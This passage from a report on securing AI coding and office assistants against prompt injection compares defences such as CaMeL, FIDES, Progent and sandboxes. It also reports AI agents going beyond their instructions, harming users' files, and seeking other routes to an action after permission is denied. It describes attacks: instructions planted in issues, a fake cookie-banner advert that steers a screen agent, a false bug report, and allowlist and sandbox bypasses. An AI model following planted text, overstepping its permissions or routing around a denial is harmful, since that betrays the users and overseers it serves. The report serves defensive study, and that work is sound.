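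An attacker can still cause a false yes or invent the meeting. Restricting the answer's length limits how much the attacker can communicate, but one wrong answer can do a lot of harm if the system uses it to decide whether to make a payment. Several short answers can also communicate a lot together, since an email that determines the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions can select any of 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

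### AgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built to measure both security and usefulness. It has 97 user tasks in four mock environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, travel booking and banking. One task is to pay a bill stored in a file. Each environment also has a set of goals for the attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every goal in the same environment gives

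40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

security cases. Later versions have more, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number above 900.

After each AgentDojo run, an ordinary program checks the environment to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might hijack it too. The build-pipeline tests showed that AgentDojo is a poor guide to security on live systems.

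The table combines results from three studies. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL, and Costa and colleagues tested FIDES. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a simpler defence, a tool filter, which has the model list the tools the task needs at the start and removes the others. The figures for GPT-4o are averages across the four environments, and those for DeepSeek-chat cover only banking.

| Design | Model and date of study | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
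|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-4o mini, February 2026 | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o mini, February 2026 | 0% | 30.0% |
| No defence | GPT-4o, May 2025 | 152 attacks | 84% |
| Ordinary assistant with labels and policies | GPT-4o, May 2025 | 0 attacks | 42% |
| FIDES with policies | GPT-4o, May 2025 | 0 attacks | 50% |
| No defence | DeepSeek-chat, October 2026 | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Tool filter | DeepSeek-chat, October 2026 | 0% | 25.0% |

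Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic assistant that has to obey the same policies. However, its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an assistant with no protection. The drop is smaller with a better model. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now old.

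The result of zero successful attacks on FIDES also depends on the researchers' judgement. AgentDojo's program counted three, but they discounted these after inspection. They excluded cases in which the policies blocked the harmful call, the policies permitted the action, or the planted text only changed some wording. The result means that no attack broke the policies, but planted text could still have an effect.

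#### What a score of zero means

With DeepSeek-chat, the tool filter stopped all four kinds of attack tried on the banking tasks. In Costa's study, however, ten attacks on those tasks got past a tool filter running on GPT-4o. The filter can't stop an attack that uses the same tools as the user's task, so its score of zero successful attacks depended partly on the model and the choice of attacks. CaMeL also scored zero, but its design blocks attacks that try to add a tool call, however well they are written. *The Same Zero* argues that identical scores can hide this difference. It also reports 11 attacks that AgentDojo's checks had missed.

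It is less certain how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes its usefulness on AgentDojo as still high, but in the *AgentSys* test an assistant using CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended assistant. *ATrust* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced task completion under attack by 33.79 percentage points. Both *AgentSys* and *ATrust* propose rival defences, so their researchers had little incentive to make CaMeL perform as well as it could.

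The choice of model probably matters too. CaMeL's planning model has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data, which is a demanding task for GPT-4o mini. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of assistants, the planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit these formats, so researchers have to add them. This takes little work and is needed only once for each set of tools, but CaMeL would do badly in any test that left the formats out.

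### Tasks that are hard to plan

AgentDojo suits designs that plan before seeing the data, because a fixed plan is enough for most of its 97 tasks. Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks in which the assistant has to change its plan after seeing the data. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition and count 20 tasks in which the right actions depend on the data.

Li and colleagues created AgentDyn to test harder cases. It has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in shopping, daily life and managing GitHub repositories. Every task requires the assistant to adapt its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a web page that asks shoppers to log in before they pay. An assistant that ignores all such instructions can't finish the task.

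The researchers considered none of the nine defences in the main comparison, which used GPT-4o, both secure and useful enough for practical use. CaMeL and the tool filter made the assistant much less useful because they depend on the initial plan. Filters such as PIGuard flagged the helpful instructions as attacks and reduced task completion to near zero. AgentDyn is deliberately hard for planning designs, while AgentDojo is easy for them, and most assistants' work probably falls between the two.

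#### Assistants that operate a screen

An assistant that clicks and types on a computer seems an even worse fit for CaMeL, since it normally looks at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for whatever might appear. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another call checks whether the description matches a condition such as "a cookie banner is visible". The program then takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

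The paper reports that this design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The protected version had five attempts at each of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection. At least one attempt succeeded on 62 tasks (57%), but the first attempt succeeded on only 31 (28%). In real use, someone would also have to recognise which attempt had worked, and a failed attempt might already have changed something on the computer.

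A reported 19% improvement for a small open model has a similar problem. The protected version completed 29.0% of tasks when given three attempts, while the ordinary version completed 24.4%, apparently with one attempt. The protected version completed about 22% on its first attempt. CaMeL used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended assistant, while an equivalent version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it calls the planning model with the full history at every step.

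Foerster and colleagues also found an attack, which they call Branch Steering, that works within the plan by misleading the assistant about what is on the screen. Many of the programs include a step that closes a cookie banner. If an attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner, the quarantined model reports the advertisement's position, and the program clicks on it and opens the attacker's website.

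CaMeL's policies offer little help with clicks because the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but attacks got past both defences.

### Fixing the bug described in an issue

Suppose an engineer asks the team assistant to "fix the bug described in this issue", and a stranger wrote the issue. The engineer has said where to find the description but not what the bug is, so the stranger's text has to influence the work. Under a design like CaMeL's, the task would divide as follows:

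| Step | What the program can fix in advance | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the issue | Which issue to fetch | The content that comes back |
| Find the cause | That a quarantined model will read the issue | The diagnosis |
| Search the code | That the search stays inside this repository | The search terms and the files it finds |
| Write a fix | Which folders may change | The new code |
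| Run the tests | The test command | What the code does when it runs, and the test results |
| Try again after a failure | The maximum number of attempts | Each new version of the fix |
| Open a pull request | The repository and the reviewer | The description and the code |

The program contains no step that deploys the service, reads the production key or posts in the chat. Instructions in the issue to do any of these therefore can't cause the tool call, even if the quarantined model follows all of the stranger's instructions.

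CaMeL's protection ends when the tests run. Its interpreter checks the call that starts them, but not what the new code does afterwards. That call looks harmless in the plan, but it runs code that the stranger's issue helped to shape. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a safer harness for coding assistants, points out that an unrestricted shell command can use the network, read secrets and install packages with all of the user's privileges. The team needs a sandbox and limited permissions to restrict what the new code can do.

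*Authority Is Not a String* treats the project's documentation, instruction files, source code and command output as untrusted, as well as the issue, so a planning model has very little trusted text to plan from.

#### Passing on only what the fix needs

Debugging is hard to plan because each step depends on the last test result. In the safest coding design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts outside code or documentation into a strict format, for instance one that limits method names to 30 characters. The team could similarly convert the issue into a form with the name of an existing function, the input, the expected result and the actual result. This would work for a report that the total is wrong when a basket is empty, but not for a bug that takes three paragraphs to explain.

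*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the separation instead. Its Explore Agent reads the issue but can't execute anything. Its Safe Agent can run commands and edit the repository but can't read the issue. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's progress and may send it a short hint about what to do next. Software enforces a length limit and runs a detector on each hint.

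The researchers tested Twin Agent on real bugs from GitHub projects, after planting instructions in the issues to write or delete a file. They report that it prevented the attacks and kept the assistant useful. Its security depends on their observation that attacks on the newest models need long texts, so a short hint shouldn't be able to take over the Safe Agent. That observation covers only current models and attacks, and a shorter attack that worked would defeat the design. CaMeL's protection against added calls doesn't depend on a similar observation.

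Twin Agent also trusts the repository. Both agents see the output of every command, so an instruction planted in a source file or a test's output could reach the Safe Agent without being subject to the length limit.

#### When the requested change is the attack

A stranger could also report a false bug, for example that customers can't log in because their security certificates have expired, and suggest that the login page accept expired certificates. The assistant reads the issue, makes the change, runs the tests and opens a pull request, as the engineer asked. Every tool call is in the plan, but the new code makes the login page less secure.

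A strict form wouldn't block this, because "expired certificate: expected accept, actual reject" fits the form. Twin Agent's length limit wouldn't block it either, since a hint to accept expired certificates takes only a few words. The engineer let the issue determine what to change, and the designs provide no way to distinguish a bad change from a good one. A reviewer who understands why the login page checks certificates could reject the change, but may be less suspicious of a pull request from the team's own assistant.

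FIDES refuses some requests of this kind. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues count these refusals as correct behaviour. By the same standard, the safe response to the engineer would be to refuse to edit any code based on a stranger's issue.

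### Policies that miss something

The guarantees depend on people writing the right policies. For example, *The Same Zero* reports that its own defence checked where a message was going by looking for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed all three.

An action can also satisfy a policy without being sensible. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions because outsiders can write them, so the model received only amounts and dates. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. The policies allowed the change because the model had used only trusted data.

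CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, so it can't enforce a rule about the task as a whole, such as that the assistant must close every incident ticket it opens. It may also complete most of a task before blocking the last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the planning model's program into a diagram of every path it could take and checks the rules on all of them before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program. Because the check simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also can't correct a wrong rule, which matters because CaMeLoT can use a language model to derive some of the rules from the user's request.

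All of these designs treat the user's request as trusted. If the head of engineering pastes the supplier's altered guide into her request, CaMeL's planning model reads the attacker's step and may write it into the program. If she attaches the guide as a file instead, the interpreter can label it as the supplier's text and apply CaMeL's policies.

### Leaks that the labels don't track

Even correct policies can let information out indirectly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that data flows CaMeL permits individually may be harmful in combination. It also lists side channels, in which an outsider learns something from how a program behaves rather than from what it sends. Suppose a program reads a confidential contract and visits a supplier's website only if the contract is worth more than a million dollars. The request contains nothing secret, but the supplier can infer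 from the visit that the contract exceeds that amount.

CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python may make such leaks harder to find. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises this choice because features such as Python's error handling make it difficult to work out in advance where information can go. It recommends a purpose-built language with simpler loops and conditions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for assistants that write and run arbitrary code.

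Costa and colleagues acknowledge the gap in FIDES. Their proof covers the data that goes into each call, but not what an observer can learn from which calls happen, when they happen or how large the messages are. To close the gap, FIDES would have to block almost every call that an outsider can observe once the assistant has read anything confidential. The team assistant would then be unable to reply to a stranger's issue after reading a customer's record.

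## Permissions, sandboxes and human approval

Any assistant that reads strangers' text may follow instructions in it, so a team also has to limit the harm this can cause. Suppose an issue filed by a stranger has taken full control of the team assistant's model for one session. The model can now request any action, and the damage depends on what the harness blocks, what the credentials allow, which addresses the network can reach and whether a person rejects the request.

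Very little in the set-up described so far would stop an attack. The assistant's cloud role can deploy code, read secrets and replace databases, and the cloud provider accepts its commands as genuine. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

### Smaller permissions for each task

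Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. When the engineer asks why last night's deployment failed, the assistant only needs to read some code and one service's logs. The team could therefore run the investigation under a read-only identity, then start a second session under a different identity to write the fix.

This separation fails if one harness holds both credentials and uses whichever one a tool call requires, because injected text could then trigger calls that use either one. The second session should also receive as little as possible from the first. It needs the diagnosis, even though a stranger may have influenced it, but not the whole log.

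A short expiry time mainly protects against stolen credentials, because a hijacked assistant's harness keeps renewing the assistant's credentials. Tying a credential to a task gives more protection. For example, the harness can request access to a payments service's logs for an investigation and stop renewing it when the investigation ends.

The team can protect the repository's main branch so that nobody can overwrite its history or merge a change without another person's review. The assistant can still push its fix to a new branch and open a pull request. The rule has to apply to the assistant's account too, and it gives little protection if a push to an unprotected branch starts a workflow that holds the deployment credential.

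### The Agents Rule of Two

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an unsupervised session may have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs [A], access to sensitive systems or private data [B], and the ability to change state or communicate externally [C]. Because [C] includes changes of state, the rule covers a hijacked deployment, which the lethal trifecta leaves out. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

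Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The operator can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The operator can remove C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

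Evoke Security (2025) objects that relying on human approval shifts the burden to users, who often handle it badly. Meta concedes that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that the rule works poorly for background tasks, where approval is disruptive or ineffective.

An operator who counts properties by session could also easily miss property A when it comes from the assistant's memory. In the memory attacks described earlier, an email planted a false note that the assistant loaded in a later session. That later session has property A even if it never opens a stranger's message.

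The rule also treats each property as either present or absent. Posting a comment and deleting a database both count as C, although deleting a database needs far more protection. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its replies.

### Permissions that change during a task

Fixed permissions are hard to set when nobody knows in advance what a task will require. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that writes a policy for each task and enforces it on every tool call. A rule can cover a tool's arguments as well as its name, so a policy might allow messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

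In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted text. The policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack. The language model proposes adding the tools for this.
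3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, finds that the new policy would allow calls that the old one blocked. The change therefore needs approval.
4. The assistant looks up the user's Slack name. The language model proposes limiting messages to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
5. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Sending email would need another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

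If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ without approval only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An attacker who fools the language model can therefore make it request more permissions, but the model can't grant them. The approver still has to distinguish step 2 from step 5, and both requests come from text in an email.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an old model, as both the assistant and the policy writer.

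| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The assistant completed about as many tasks as before. On another test, Agent Security Bench, automatic approval cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent also cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

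The 1.0% figure depended on GPT-4o writing good policies and mostly ignoring the planted text. The rule about expansions did not contribute, because the software approved all of them. The 0% figure is based on a reviewer who would refuse to add a malicious address, so it shows what an ideal reviewer could achieve. For a real team, the more encouraging result is that only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

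Shi and colleagues report that attacks aimed at the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly. Later attacks by Ma and colleagues, on a different model, succeeded more often.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for not addressing attacks on the assistant's replies and for depending on policies that people can get wrong. It also warns that malicious tool results may cause an update to loosen the policy. The approval step prevents this only if the approver rejects updates that wrongly expand permissions.

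Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as the false bug report meant to get the login page changed to accept expired certificates. Its protection, like CaMeL's, ends once the code under test starts running.

### How allowlists and sandboxes fail

Coding tools commonly restrict the shell in two ways. An allowlist names commands that may run without approval. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses any command can reach.

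An allowlist has to predict what a command will do from its text, and shells offer many ways to write one command inside another. Cursor has fixed this kind of flaw at least three times:

| Record | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54131, August 2025 | An unlisted command could run inside a listed one | 1.3 |
| HiddenLayer's advisory, November 2025 | A different way of nesting commands had the same effect | 2.0 |
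| CVE-2026-22708, January 2026 | Some commands built into the shell ran without being on the list | 2.3 |

The first comes from a record published by MITRE (2025), which runs the public catalogue of software flaws, and the second from HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025). Cursor considered its allowlist a best-effort measure, not a security boundary.

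The third flaw also undermined human approval. According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), which cites Cursor's advisory, injected text could use the unlisted commands to change environment variables that other programs read. Docker explains that a developer could then approve an ordinary Git command and unknowingly run the attacker's code. The MITRE record gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when the record appeared.

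A sandbox can restrict commands without interpreting them, but other software has to set its limits correctly. OpenAI's Codex CLI was supposed to let commands write only inside the folder where the user had started the session. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes a bug that let the program accept a folder suggested by the model as the boundary. A hijacked model could therefore have moved the boundary and written files or run commands elsewhere on the machine.

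OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 of Codex CLI and version 0.4.12 of its editor extension, according to the copy of its advisory kept by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's incident response centre. Codex now bases the boundary on where the session began.

The flaw did not affect the sandbox's separate block on network access. An attacker could have damaged files but would have had trouble sending them anywhere, which is a good reason to enforce file and network limits separately. Running the assistant on a temporary machine adds another barrier, because a program planted there disappears when the machine is deleted. The team should keep personal files, browser sessions and long-lived keys off that machine.

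### Limits on outward connections

The team assistant has to reach the repository, the cloud provider and a source of software packages, so the team can't use the simplest network limit, which is to block everything. The team can instead route the assistant's traffic through a proxy, a program that permits connections only to approved addresses. This would have stopped many of the attacks described earlier from contacting the attacker's server, and it makes it harder for an attacker to use a small injected instruction to fetch a larger program.

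A list of approved addresses is not enough when an approved service can carry data for anyone, as EchoLeak showed. The proxy should also limit what the assistant can do at each address. For example, it could let the assistant write to the team's repository but not to others, and block public comments from any session that has read private data. DNS queries need limits too, since the 0DIN demonstration used DNS to deliver a command.

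Limits on network access make ordinary work harder. An assistant that can reach only an internal copy of approved packages can't try a new library until someone adds it. It also can't look up an unfamiliar error on the web unless the team gives that job to a separate session without private data.

### Whether people catch dangerous requests

The Rule of Two, Progent and most allowlists all leave a decision to a person when software can't make it. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. Because most requests are harmless, that figure alone doesn't show how carefully users read them, and a better test is whether they refuse dangerous ones.

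Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in 2026 without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943.

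Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue matters, but most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh, so asking for approval less often would not be enough.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The testers had none of their own code at risk, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

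People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. They may have done better partly because they saw far fewer prompts than in a long coding session, and the prompts concerned everyday matters such as spending money or deleting something.

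Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they usually still had to make the decision themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. A "never" rule would have protected them better, but few were willing to set one.

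#### What developers do with the prompts

Many developers reduce the number of approval prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program to run, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

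*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that learns from those approvals could grant standing permission for actions that a tired user approved out of habit.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt hadn't made the action's effect clear. People mostly report things that go wrong, so these counts don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

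Asking a person to approve more requests can make an assistant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who pays less attention with each request, so every harmless request lowers the chance of catching a later dangerous one. The study had no human participants, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits its assumption.

### Saving approval for what the team can't undo

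Approval prompts usually show a command, but the reviewer needs to know its effects. A request to run a set-up script looks routine even if the script would delete a folder. For a deployment, the approval screen should show the service and version, the changes to code and settings, where any data will go, who asked, and whether the team can reverse the deployment. It should also list any text from strangers that the assistant read beforehand. Ordinary software, not the model, has to produce this screen, as with confirmations over a second channel.

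People may also judge a whole plan more carefully than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual requests. This is weak evidence about security, since a user might reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem. Still, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start. It also suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones, and never allowing some actions.

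The assistant could edit files on a temporary machine without asking, because the team can throw the machine away. It should need approval to email customers, because nobody can take back a sent email. It should be unable to delete backups, however persuasive the request.

An automated check can review many of the actions that would otherwise need human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model that judges each action receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the tool results or the assistant's explanations. An instruction planted in a tool result therefore can't reach that model directly. In an early test, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

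Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. But its own testers rarely reviewed carefully, so the advice makes sense only if reviewers have few decisions to make, a clear account of each, and enough time to read it.

A refusal has to cover the effect of a command, not just the command itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents denied permission look for another way to get the same result. Auto mode stops the assistant and calls in a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

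### Recovery and revocation

Some attacks will get past all of these measures. The team then needs to know what the assistant did, stop it and repair the damage. Each session should have its own identity, and the cloud provider and repository should send their records somewhere the assistant can't alter them. If every session shares one account, the team can't tell the hijacked session from the others and has to shut them all down.

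To cut off a session, the team has to stop the harness from requesting new credentials and cancel those it already holds. Cline deleted the wrong token, so the team should practise these steps. Cancelling credentials doesn't remove anything the attacker has already left behind, such as code in the live service or a false note in the assistant's memory.

Backups belong in a separate account that neither the assistant nor the live service can delete from. The team should regularly restore one to check that it works. Restoring a backup still loses whatever customers entered after it was made, and it cannot undo the theft of a password or unsend a message.

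### The team assistant before and after

The next table applies these changes to the team assistant.

| Access | Before | After | Work that becomes slower or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' issues | Read in the session that holds every permission | Read in a session with no secrets or cloud access | Comparing an issue with a customer's records |
| Logs | Every log in the account | One service's logs, until the task ends | Tracing a fault across several services |
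| Secrets | Any that the deployment role can read | None | Finding out that a stored password is wrong |
| Code | Can change the main branch | Can open a pull request from a new branch | Every fix waits for a reviewer |
| Deployment | Any code or settings, at any time | Can request a reviewed version, which a person approves | A repair at night needs someone awake |
| Databases and permissions | Can replace or edit them | Can't change them | Engineers make these changes themselves |
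| Network | Any address | The repository, approved packages and the cloud provider | Trying new libraries and searching the web |
| Chat | Any channel | The conversation where the task began | Warning another team directly |
| Backups | Stored where the role can delete them | Stored in a separate account | Extra storage and regular practice restores |

Losing the nightly repair is probably hardest to accept, because fixing a broken service quickly is one of the main reasons to have the assistant. The team could let the assistant restore the previous version of a service without approval, since engineers can reverse that in the morning. An attacker might use this permission to bring back an old security hole, so the team should exclude versions with known security holes.

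When the engineer now asks the assistant to fix last night's deployment, the assistant reads the log, writes a change on a temporary machine and opens a pull request. If a stranger has planted text in the log, the assistant may misdiagnose the problem and write a flawed change. It can't release the change or delete the customer database, but the engineer could still approve the flawed change, especially if it is the twentieth pull request they have reviewed that day.
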